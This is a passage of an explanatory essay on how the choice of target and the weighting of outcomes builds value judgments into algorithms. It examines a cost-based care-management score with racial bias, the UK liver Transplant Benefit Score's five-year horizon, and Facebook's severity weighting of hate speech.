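| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by less than five percentage points on the first three measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom one. A buyer who compared only the models' accuracy might think the choice hardly mattered. A person whose illness has not led to much spending has little chance of a high score unless the label counts illness itself.

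Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had taken those with the worst predicted health. The doctors' judgment closed less than a tenth of the gap between those two figures.

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a guide in which Obermeyer and other researchers advise developers to worry about what an algorithm predicts before worrying about its inputs. They say that race and postcode may improve the prediction if the target is right, but that an algorithm with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. This last claim is too strong if it means that inputs make no difference, since later work on leaving out inputs found that the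 choice of inputs can change how much harm a biased target does.

Counting chronic conditions also involves value judgments. A plain count gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and it ranks a patient with one devastating illness below a patient with three mild ones. It also includes only diagnosed conditions, so it can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. If Black patients' illnesses are more often missed this way, the study may have understated the disparity.

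*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which re-analysed the study's data, agrees that chronic conditions are an imperfect target. It also found that the errors in using cost to measure need differed between patients in the programme and those outside it. One likely reason is that the programme's nurses arrange more care, which raises their patients' bills. A model retrained on those bills could give people high scores partly because the programme had already chosen them.

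### The case for predicting cost

Cost was an understandable choice. Insurers have a legitimate interest in spending less, as do hospitals whose contracts make them bear some of the financial risk, and the patients with the largest future bills look like the obvious place to save. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable. They point out that non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar models, and that the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) also accepts that some users want to forecast spending, but recommends a different target where need matters most.

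The study did not name the product, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group. The company responded that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but the researchers had objected to using cost to measure need.

Even for an insurer that cares only about money, total cost is a doubtful target. Care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer that wants to save money should therefore look for patients whose costs are avoidable. Using avoidable cost as the label raises the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent, more than half way to the 26.7 per cent that the health label produces. Much of the disparity therefore had no good commercial reason. The remaining difference reflects a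 real conflict between saving money and helping the sickest, and an insurer that chose savings would have to justify that priority openly.

### Barocas and Selbst on defining the problem

Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of data analysis, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst had described this kind of fault four years earlier. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), they told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that employers who want software to find "good" workers must first define "good" as something measurable. Reasonable people will define it differently, and some definitions may exclude more members of a protected group than others.

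Their testimony lists other routes to discrimination. The records used for training may contain past managers' prejudices or too few examples from some groups. They may also lack the details that would reveal ability in people with unusual backgrounds. A useful predictor may also be closely correlated with a protected trait. Evolv, a company that forecast how soon employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It dropped the variable because residential segregation meant that distance could reveal race.

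Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Models of the second kind predict accurately, and so reproduce real inequalities between groups. US law on indirect discrimination handles them badly, because an employer can cite their accuracy in its defence. A court can still ask whether the quality a model predicts matters for the job, so an employer that defines the problem carelessly can be liable. Their full article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), concludes that better efforts to remove prejudice will not be enough and that the law must rethink what discrimination and fairness mean.

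The care-management score fits this account closely. The model predicted spending very well, and the error came earlier, when someone chose spending to represent need. But the hospital's programme had a stated purpose, to help patients with complex health needs, whereas in hiring there may be no correct definition of a good worker. Researchers could check the score against blood tests, and employers have no comparable test of merit. This makes the error easier to identify than in most of the cases Barocas and Selbst had in mind.

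### Prince and Schwarcz on models that find proxies

The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz describe a different mechanism in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They say that proxy discrimination occurs only when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and that effect is at least part of the reason the practice is useful to whoever adopts it.

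They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns to make testing for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers, more available to African Americans. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants. It would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer added genetic test results to the model, so it is a proxy for genes. If the insurer added race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before, so on their definition the insurer is not using it as a proxy for race, even if its prices hurt Black applicants more.

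No one has to intend this. When the law forbids the use of a trait that really does predict the outcome, a model with enough data will find substitutes for it, and banning the obvious substitutes leads to obscure ones. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons why a forbidden trait might be predictive:

| Type | Why the trait predicts the outcome | Example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
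| Causal | It causes the outcome | The gene for Huntington's disease | No |
| Opaque | It tracks a cause that nobody can yet measure well | Sex as a guide to careful driving | Perhaps later, for example from sensors that record sudden stops |
| Indirect | It tracks a measurable cause that is missing from the data | Sex as a guide to height | Yes |

The care-management score meets the first of Prince and Schwarcz's conditions when equally sick patients are compared, but it is much less clear that it meets the second. Past spending also predicts future spending among white patients, so it would remain a strong predictor in a model that included race. Some other inputs might be useful partly because they indicate race. Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, so any clue to race could slightly improve a cost forecast. But removing those inputs would leave most of the problem in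 place, since a Black patient's own low bills would still lower her score.

The remedies also differ. Prince and Schwarcz expect indirect proxy discrimination to fall as models get more data, whereas more data makes a cost model better at reproducing unequal spending. Changing the label greatly reduced the bias in the care-management score, but it would not help with the Facebook group. An insurer that sets prices does want to predict future claims, and the gene variants would predict them however the insurer defined its target.

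Barocas and Selbst therefore explain this case better, but Prince and Schwarcz's account becomes more relevant once developers correct the label. A model that predicts illness well will give higher scores to many disabled and older people, even if the developers delete disability and age from the data. Those people benefit when a programme uses the scores to offer extra nurses, but they would pay more if a health insurer used the same scores to set premiums, which is why the Affordable Care Act stops insurers from pricing by medical history.

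### After the study

Before publication, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national sample of 3.7 million of its commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in the sample had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the two teams replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This test used existing data, so it does not show which version hospitals later used.

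The replication on the manufacturer's own data extends the findings well beyond the original medical centre, though not to other companies' products. This answers part of a common criticism, stressed in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, that the findings concern one algorithm at one centre. There is some evidence that the problem is wider. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained care-management models on a nationally representative survey and found that these also inherited racial bias from health spending. Simple statistical corrections reduced the bias significantly.

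On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue that carried the study, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their complaint that relying on past spending favoured white patients, who had had better access to care. The letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, so the regulators were objecting to indirect discrimination.

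*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that Congress asked a federal health research agency in 2020 to review "race- and ethnicity-based algorithms". Read literally, that phrase would cover a kidney-function formula that adjusted its results for Black patients, but not the care-management score, which did not use race. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that researchers still had no agreed quantitative method for testing whether models already in use were biased.

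In *Fair-Enough AI*, a more recent legal paper, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) treat the case as an easy one. They call it a "biased objective function" and think developers could probably correct it without making the system less fair in any other way. They contrast it with cases in which reducing bias means accepting more errors or collecting more private data, and they criticise regulators for not saying which of these goals should take priority. The label experiments broadly support them, since the main drawback of switching the label to health was that the top group accounted for less of the total spending. However, their explanation of the disparity is narrower than the original one, because they say that Black patients more often declined treatment, for financial and other reasons, and leave out how doctors behaved towards them.

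Attention has since moved to language models. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) cites the 2019 study as an early example of bias in allocating health care, alongside later evidence of racial bias in the medical answers and radiology reports that language models produce. Its experiments examine how a model's recommendation shifts during a conversation, compared with its answer when asked once. Such a model may be harder to correct than Impact Pro, whose makers could replace its single target variable, cost, with a measure of health. A general-purpose language model that recommends who should get care has no separate cost label to replace.

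## The UK liver-allocation score and its five-year limit

The care-management score predicted the wrong quantity. A score that predicts the right one, such as how long people will live, can still rank them badly if it covers too short a period. Since March 2018 the UK has offered many donated livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer each patient would live with the liver than without it. The estimate covers only the next five years, so it leaves out most of the extra life a 30-year-old would gain from a successful transplant.

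### How the score works

Under the old system, the local transplant centre was offered a liver first, and its doctors generally gave it to their sickest suitable patient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the national system that replaced the old one aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation across the UK, had 781 people on its liver waiting list at the end of March 2025.

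When a liver becomes available, a computer works out this sum for each eligible patient:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both terms count only the next five years, or 1,826 days. The exact definition, in NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, is the area between two survival curves. A survival curve shows what proportion of similar patients would still be alive on each day. If S₁(t) is the proportion alive t days after a transplant and S₀(t) is the proportion alive without one, then:

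Score = Σ (over days *t* from 1 to 1,826) of [S₁(t) − S₀(t)]

Statistical models estimate the two curves from the records of past patients. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the models now use 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient's age is one of them, so this score uses a protected trait directly, unlike the care-management algorithm, whose makers left out race. The list of inputs doesn't show whether being older raises or lowers a patient's score.

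The score is used only for some livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria. Patients who will die within days without a transplant come first, and children have priority for some organs. When a liver from an adult donor reaches the ordinary adult list, there is a 90 per cent chance that the computer will rank patients by score. Otherwise, the liver goes to people with certain rarer conditions, in order of waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which are about twice as likely to fail, go to local centres, where doctors choose the recipient.

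### Working the subtraction

Researchers calculated scores for 1,808 patients with complete data who had attended Edinburgh's liver transplant unit between 2002 and 2023. These are the median predictions for two age groups:

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Days alive without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |

The median scores were 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger, so the older group's predicted benefit is almost twice as large. These scores differ slightly from the bottom row because the difference between two medians is not the same as the median of each patient's own difference. Differences in predicted survival without a transplant account for 598 of the 624 days between the two groups.

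The two groups were equally ill by the usual blood-test measures. Both had a median score of 56 on UKELD, the severity measure that most centres used before 2018. Some patients aged over 60 could get an allocation score high enough for a likely offer even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high.

The five-year limit explains why survival after the transplant makes so little difference to the score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 per cent of recipients are still alive after five years. Almost every group can therefore expect about 4.5 of the possible five years. Because this figure barely varies, the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a liver, although the agency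 adopted it to take account of what happens after the transplant.

The agency's own simulation pointed the same way before the launch. Its statisticians replayed 2013, with 1,287 new patients and 629 donors, under four rules:

| Who gets the liver | Patients who died or became too ill | Years lived by all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Whoever would die soonest without it | 48 | 5,187 |
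| Whoever would live longest with it | 95 | 4,779 |
| Whoever has the most to gain | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by need alone prevented as many deaths as ranking by benefit and produced 606 of the 681 extra years. The other 75 years, about 1.4 per cent of the total, came from also predicting survival after the transplant.

### Stretching the horizon

A five-year limit gives each day of life in the first five years a weight of 1 and each later day a weight of 0. Two invented patients illustrate how much this matters. One is 65 and would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 years with one. The other is 35 and would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 30 years with one.

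| Time horizon | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 35-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | The 65-year-old |
| 10 years | 9.3 years | 7.6 years | The 65-year-old |
| 15 years | 11.3 years | 12.6 years | The 35-year-old |
| 30 years | 11.3 years | 27.6 years | The 35-year-old |

Doubling the horizon to ten years leaves the older patient ahead by the same margin. Both patients would be alive up to the twelfth year after a transplant, so until then each year added to the horizon adds a year to both gains. After that, only the younger patient's gain grows, and it overtakes the older patient's at a horizon of 13.7 years. A committee could therefore choose a longer horizon in good faith without changing the order of these two patients.

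Real patients differ less neatly. Alim, Lawendy and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, used American records to match transplant recipients with similar patients who had not received a liver, then compared their survival over 16 years:

| Age | Years alive with a transplant | Years alive without one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
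| 18 to 29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30 to 49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50 to 69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
| 70 or over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

On these figures, a 16-year horizon moves people in their thirties and forties just ahead of people in their fifties and sixties, and well ahead of those over 70. The youngest adults still gain less than the middle groups because they survive longest without a transplant. The comparison probably understates the youngest adults' gain, since many will live well past the sixteenth year. It also leaves out recipients who died in the first year, and most of the matched patients had fairly mild disease, unlike those at the front of a waiting list. Even so, it suggests that a longer horizon would not necessarily put every younger patient ahead of every older one.

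### Why five years, and who objected

The developers chose five years because of the data they had. Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. The models used data from patients who had joined the waiting list or received a liver between 2006 and 2012, and the agency was choosing between schemes by 2014, so few of those patients could have been followed for much longer than five years. Predicting the later years would have required extrapolation, but leaving them out meant treating them as worth nothing, which is also a guess and one that no one seems to have believed.

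A patient group formally objected in 2015, three years before the launch. It warned that capping survival at five years would underestimate what younger patients gain, and that the model ignored the extra years lost when a young person dies. It also said that a long wait particularly harms a young adult's career and family life, and that "younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives".

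The group made two complaints that call for different remedies. A longer horizon would address the first, about the missing years. The second is about fairness over a whole life, and it would still apply if a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old each stood to gain ten years. To address it, the agency would have to give extra weight to people who have lived fewer years, and follow-up data cannot determine how much.

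The scheme went ahead with the five-year cap in place. Narayanan and colleagues note that the developers list the cap among the algorithm's limitations in a 2024 paper but don't mention that it lowers young people's priority. They suspect the developers never realised how large the effect was. They also blame a habit of checking an algorithm's inputs for bias but neglecting its target variable.

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the agency to give more weight to the years after the fifth, now that longer records exist, and to re-examine how the formula uses age. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

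### The cancer error

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) brought another fault in the score to wider notice. Adding liver cancer to a patient's details, with everything else unchanged, increased the original formula's estimate of how long the patient would survive on the waiting list. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means a smaller predicted benefit from one, so cancer lowered the score. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years, excluding the months in 2020 when the pandemic suspended it.

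Narayanan and colleagues trace the problem to separate models for patients with and without cancer, each built only from that group's records. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other respects. Each model could look sensible on its own, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same imaginary patient through both. Because British law treats cancer as a disability, the error also disadvantaged people with a protected trait.

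The agency re-estimated the models in October 2022. In May 2023 it also removed the effect of one input, whether the patient was in hospital. In 2025 the seven patient organisations were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

The implausible prediction was a specific error that the developers could fix. The age gap remained after the same revision because the improved estimates still covered only five years of survival.

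### The case for the score

The main argument for the scheme is that fewer people died waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after transplantation did not worsen. Many of its authors helped to build or run the scheme, but they used registry data that the agency publishes regularly.

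The scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, and mortality, which had differed by age, also became about equal. This has a serious moral defence, since someone who thinks each patient has an equal claim to survive the wait can regard the old system as unfair to older patients and the new one as a correction. But that defence doesn't fit the agency's stated aim of gaining more years of life, because equalising deaths and maximising years can require opposite choices.

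The argument became public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver. Her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

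The agency rejected the claim that nobody under 40 could receive a liver through the score, saying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so over the previous three financial years and that another 285 had received livers by other routes. Those figures disprove the claim, but judging whether young adults had a fair chance would also require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

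More than two thirds of those younger recipients got their livers outside the score. Some of the other routes are for emergencies. Another is the local allocation of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which has let doctors help patients whom the score ranks low. A young patient in that position may therefore receive one of these livers, which have twice the risk of failure.

If someone challenged the use of age in court, the agency could try to justify it, and its evidence on deaths would matter a great deal. Its explanation for the five-year limit would be harder to rely on because longer records are now available.

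### Monitoring and the formal review

The latest figures are less impressive than the early ones. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant:

| Time since joining the list | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 to 11% | 6 to 12% |
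| Two years | 12 to 14% | 9 to 14% |

The ranges run from the scheme's worst year, when it did no better than the old system, to its best, when it did much better. The pandemic disrupted part of the period. The scheme has not consistently halved deaths, as the simulation suggested it might, but the simulation applied the score to both kinds of donor. In practice, patients selected using the score received a little over a third of the livers transplanted in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

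These before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of sharing livers nationally, which began on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, or a better measure of need, accounts for much of the improvement. The mix of ages among recipients did change significantly over the period, according to the review, while the median age of people joining the list stayed between 54 and 56.

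A formal review considered whether to keep the scheme. Its recommendations go to the agency's medical director and senior managers, who make the final decision, according to the British Liver Trust. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft in September 2025, describes the main proposals. The review committee wanted a simpler score based on need, with measures such as quality of life alongside the blood tests. It recommended that the formula stop using age as an "unadjusted variable". Patients would be able to appeal, and anyone affected would have a tool for calculating scores.

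A score based on need would benefit younger patients because people with equally severe disease would get more similar scores, whatever their ages. The median patients in the Edinburgh data, both with a UKELD of 56, would rank about equally. The score would not count the decades that the 2015 objectors wanted counted, and the agency would in effect stop trying to maximise years of life, which the five-year version hardly achieved.

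Deleting age from the formula would be a weaker remedy because the models also use the type of liver disease, and a condition that usually begins in a person's twenties or thirties gives information about age. Narayanan and colleagues think that removing sensitive inputs usually fails and can backfire. They would prefer that the agency collect better data, or constrain the algorithm so that recipients' ages match a distribution that society has agreed is fair. The second option requires an explicit decision about how many livers each age group should receive, which nobody has to make under the present formula.

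In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that statisticians were studying the effects the recommendations would have. No decision to replace the liver score appears to have been made by early December 2026. Earlier progress had also been slow, and PSC Support complained that changes agreed more than five years before had still not taken effect.

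The agency did change an age rule for another organ. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and had waited five times as long. The heart rule explicitly ranked children lower, and doctors and families campaigned against it. The liver score's effect on young adults came from a technical limit, and patients needed a calculator to see it.

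### MELD and the points for women

The United States ranks liver patients by urgency, using the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD). MELD does not estimate how long patients would live after a transplant, so it has no equivalent of the five-year limit, and it does not give adults priority by age. But it ranked women too low, even though the formula did not include sex.

The cause was creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys clear from the blood. A high level suggests failing kidneys, which make liver disease more dangerous. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have a lower reading than a man whose kidneys are equally bad. The original formula adds 9.57 times the natural logarithm of creatinine. If a man and a woman have equally poor kidneys, but his reading is 2.0 milligrams per decilitre and hers is 1.6, he gets 9.57 × ln(2.0 ÷ 1.6) = 2.1 more points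 than she does.

The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect in 2023. It makes several changes to the formula, including an extra 1.33 points for women. HRSA's *Six-Month Monitoring Report for Updated Liver Urgency Policy Shows Continued Success*, from the federal agency that oversees American transplantation, compares the six months before and after the update:

| Recipients of livers from deceased donors | Before | After |
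|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,498 | 1,751 |
| All patients ranked by MELD | 4,214 | 4,384 |

Transplants for women rose by 17 per cent, and women's share of the total rose from about 36 to 40 per cent. The total number of transplants also increased, which helped keep the number for men roughly the same. Transplant rates became more equal between tall and short patients. Removals from the list because of death or severe illness did not change significantly, though six months is a short time in which to detect a difference.

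A formula that gives women extra points treats people differently because of their sex, but it does so to give equally ill patients equal scores, which the version that ignored sex failed to do. Because the points correct a measurement error, someone who rejects any special priority for women can still support the extra points. Age in the British score is harder to settle this way. Older patients may in fact die sooner without a transplant, and people would still have to decide how much that should count against a younger patient's later years.

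Britain may have moved in the other direction on sex. The agency's 2018 list of inputs included gender, but the list in its current policy omits it and still includes creatinine. If a low creatinine reading makes a woman look likely to survive longer without a transplant, it will lower her Transplant Benefit Score. Other inputs may compensate. Comparing the scores of men and women whose kidneys work equally well, as measured by a test that does not depend on muscle, would show whether they do.

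## Facebook's severity scores for hate speech

No test can settle how much an abusive post harms the people it attacks, so a social media company that ranks posts by harm has to rely on judgment. Until 2020 Facebook counted equivalent attacks the same, whatever race or sex they targeted. It then gave attacks on some groups lower scores. In 2025 its parent company, Meta, cut back automatic searches for violations it considered less severe.

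### One rule for every race and sex

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica published the contents of slides that Facebook used to train its moderators. One slide contained a question about which of three groups the rules protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The answer was white men. Moderators deleted slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack if the target was a "protected category", such as a race, a sex or a religious affiliation. White men qualified because race and sex were both on the list, but black children did not because age was missing.

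An insult to Black children therefore had a harm weight of zero, even if nobody involved held any view about Black children. According to ProPublica, Facebook later added age to the list. White men remained protected because a rule against attacks on any race or sex also covers them.

Facebook's rules ranked attacks by type. Tier 1 was for violent and dehumanizing speech, while Tiers 2 and 3 were for statements of inferiority, contempt or disgust, and calls for exclusion. The rules protected most protected groups against all three tiers. Migrants had "quasi-protected" status, which covered them only against Tier 1, so a user could call them "filthy" but not "filth".

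Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, defended equal rules as a consistent standard for a global community that disagrees about what is acceptable. The law professor Danielle Citron objected that these rules would "protect the people who least need it".

Facebook reconsidered the rule for gender at a policy meeting in January 2019. According to notes published by Facebook (2019), people in its research saw "boys are gross" as less severe than "the trans community is gross", although both broke the rules. One option was to make gender quasi-protected, so that Facebook would remove only Tier 1 attacks. The change would have applied equally to every gender, but men received more of the Tier 1 attacks (moderators classed "men are trash" as dehumanizing) and women received more of the others. Facebook would therefore have removed more attacks on men than on women, and left up much of the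 routine abuse of trans and non-binary people.

Facebook kept its existing rule. Many of the women's groups it consulted agreed because they expected separate protection for women to provoke a backlash, but other women were angrier. In *Men Are Scum*, Nurik (2019) interviewed women whom Facebook had censored for such remarks and treated the deletions as gender-based censorship.

### What users judged worst

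Later in 2019, Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech from the platform. The Washington Post, which obtained internal documents about the project, reported that five of the ten posts rated worst attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people. The researchers expected their bosses to worry about conservative opinion, so they also visited White conservatives in Southern states, who gave similar answers.

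In 2019, 55 per cent of the content that Facebook users reported as most harmful was aimed at Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people. But the software that deleted hate speech automatically was removing different content. According to an April 2020 document, roughly 90 per cent of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of statements of contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at White people and men.

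These percentages describe different sets of posts, and the period behind the 90 per cent is unclear. If most of the posts that broke the rules were mild insults about men, software that worked equally well on every post would also remove mostly insults about men. The software's consistent failure to catch the most derogatory racist posts is better evidence of a fault. The software could not tell abusive slurs from friendly use within a group, so Facebook had stopped it from deleting many slurs automatically, to avoid silencing minorities. As a result, some of the worst abuse of minorities stayed up.

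The survey ranked real posts, which differ in wording as well as in target, so it cannot isolate how much the target matters. The violent comment about White people reached the top ten, which suggests that respondents also cared about the kind of attack.

An invented example shows how software can look successful while missing what users mind most. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules, of which 900 are mild insults and 100 are severe attacks. The last column counts one severe attack as equal to 20 mild insults:

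| Software | Mild insults removed | Severe attacks removed | Share of posts removed | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | 0 | 85% | 29% |
| B | 0 | 100 | 10% | 69% |

Program A is better if a severe attack is judged less than 8.5 times as bad as a mild insult, and Program B is better if it is judged more than 8.5 times as bad. A manager who simply counts posts treats the two as equally bad and will choose A. In 2019 Facebook said publicly that its software caught more than 80 per cent of hate speech before anyone reported it, a figure that also counts every post equally.

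### What Facebook adopted and what it refused

In December 2019 the researchers proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and mixed-race people. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could still report other posts. The researchers hoped to add more groups after retraining the software.

Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice-president for global public policy, and other executives rejected most of this in February 2020. They thought it protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism, since the software would no longer delete contempt for women or Mexicans. According to a paper prepared for Kaplan, "conservative partners" might also object, because they regarded hate towards trans people as an expression of opinion. A company spokesman said that Kaplan's concern was the hate speech that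 would stay up. One of his examples was contempt for multiracial people, even though they were one of the five groups.

The executives did accept a smaller change, which engineers announced internally in October 2020. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) report in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* that Facebook gave types of attack numerical scores weighted by perceived harm. "Gay people are disgusting" now took priority for deletion over "Men are pigs". Facebook classed contempt for White people, men and Americans as "low-sensitivity", so it still broke the rules but the software no longer deleted it. As a result, Facebook deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day.

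| Target of a contemptuous post | Old system | Researchers' plan | Adopted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or mixed-race people | Automatic deletion | Automatic deletion | Automatic deletion |
| Women or Mexicans | Automatic deletion | Only if reported | Automatic deletion |
| White people, men or Americans | Automatic deletion | Only if reported | Only if reported |

The executives objected to a plan that favoured some groups over others, then approved one that put three groups at the bottom. In practice, the two plans differed in the middle row. People involved in the project called the result a half-measure. They said it left minorities more likely to encounter racist posts because it removed less of the mild abuse and did too little about the severe abuse.

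### Should a company rank groups?

People who favour weighting argue that the same words can harm some groups more than others, because an insult can add to a long history of violence and exclusion for one group and be a passing annoyance for another. Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change welcomed the 2020 change as enforcement that "takes power and historical dynamics into account".

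Applying the same rules to insults against every race also restricted what Black users could say. Describing racism often meant criticising White people, and the software deleted their posts. Some learned to write "wipipo" for "white people" to avoid this. Lowering the score for insults to White people meant fewer wrongful deletions for these users, whether or not it helped the targets of abuse.

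The opposing argument is that a company discriminates if it deletes an insult to a Muslim and leaves up the same insult to a White person. That person may be poor, isolated or the only White pupil in their school, and an average for White people doesn't reflect that. Someone also has to choose which groups get more protection. Facebook applies one set of standards to billions of people, but the group most exposed to violence differs from country to country. Choosing by survey is risky. American users rated abuse of minorities as worst, but where most people despise a minority, the same method could give abuse of that minority the lowest score.

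The memo about conservative partners suggests that the executives' motives were partly political, but that does not refute this argument. The argument also does not make the old system neutral. Equal scores gave most of the protection to the groups that attracted the most insults software could easily recognise, which on Facebook's own figures were White people and men. Facebook wrote down the priority in the weighted scores, but its researchers had to count deletions to discover the one in the equal scores. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law made this point when he said that Facebook had already put its thumb on the scale.

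The survey supports giving mild insults a lower priority, since even the White conservatives agreed about which posts were worst. It gives weaker support for using a fixed list of five groups. Facebook could have scored each combination of wording and target, which would have ranked a vicious attack on women above a mild one on any group.

### The 2025 severity threshold

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would concentrate on "illegal and high-severity violations". He planned to rely on user reports for less severe violations and to require "much higher confidence" before the filters removed anything (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). Meta's examples of high-severity violations were terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. The Center for Countering Digital Hate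 warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that Meta could halt 97 per cent of its enforcement in areas including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence.

Hate speech by definition attacks people for a protected trait, whereas anyone can lose money to a scam. Searching for fraud while waiting for reports of hate speech therefore moves protection away from the groups that receive most of the hate, even though the threshold mentions no group.

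Meta based its case on wrongful removals. In December 2024 it was deleting millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten deletions were mistakes. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved mistakes in the United States within a quarter by switching off unreliable systems, raising thresholds and sometimes requiring several reviews. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent.

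Fewer deletions mean fewer wrongful deletions even if accuracy stays the same, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A better measure is precision, the share of deletions that are correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91 per cent on Facebook, or roughly one mistake in eleven deletions, a modest improvement on the 2024 estimate. The benefit could still be large for some groups. Kayyali doubts that errors fall evenly on all users and cites a leaked document reporting that Facebook's terrorism filters wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time.

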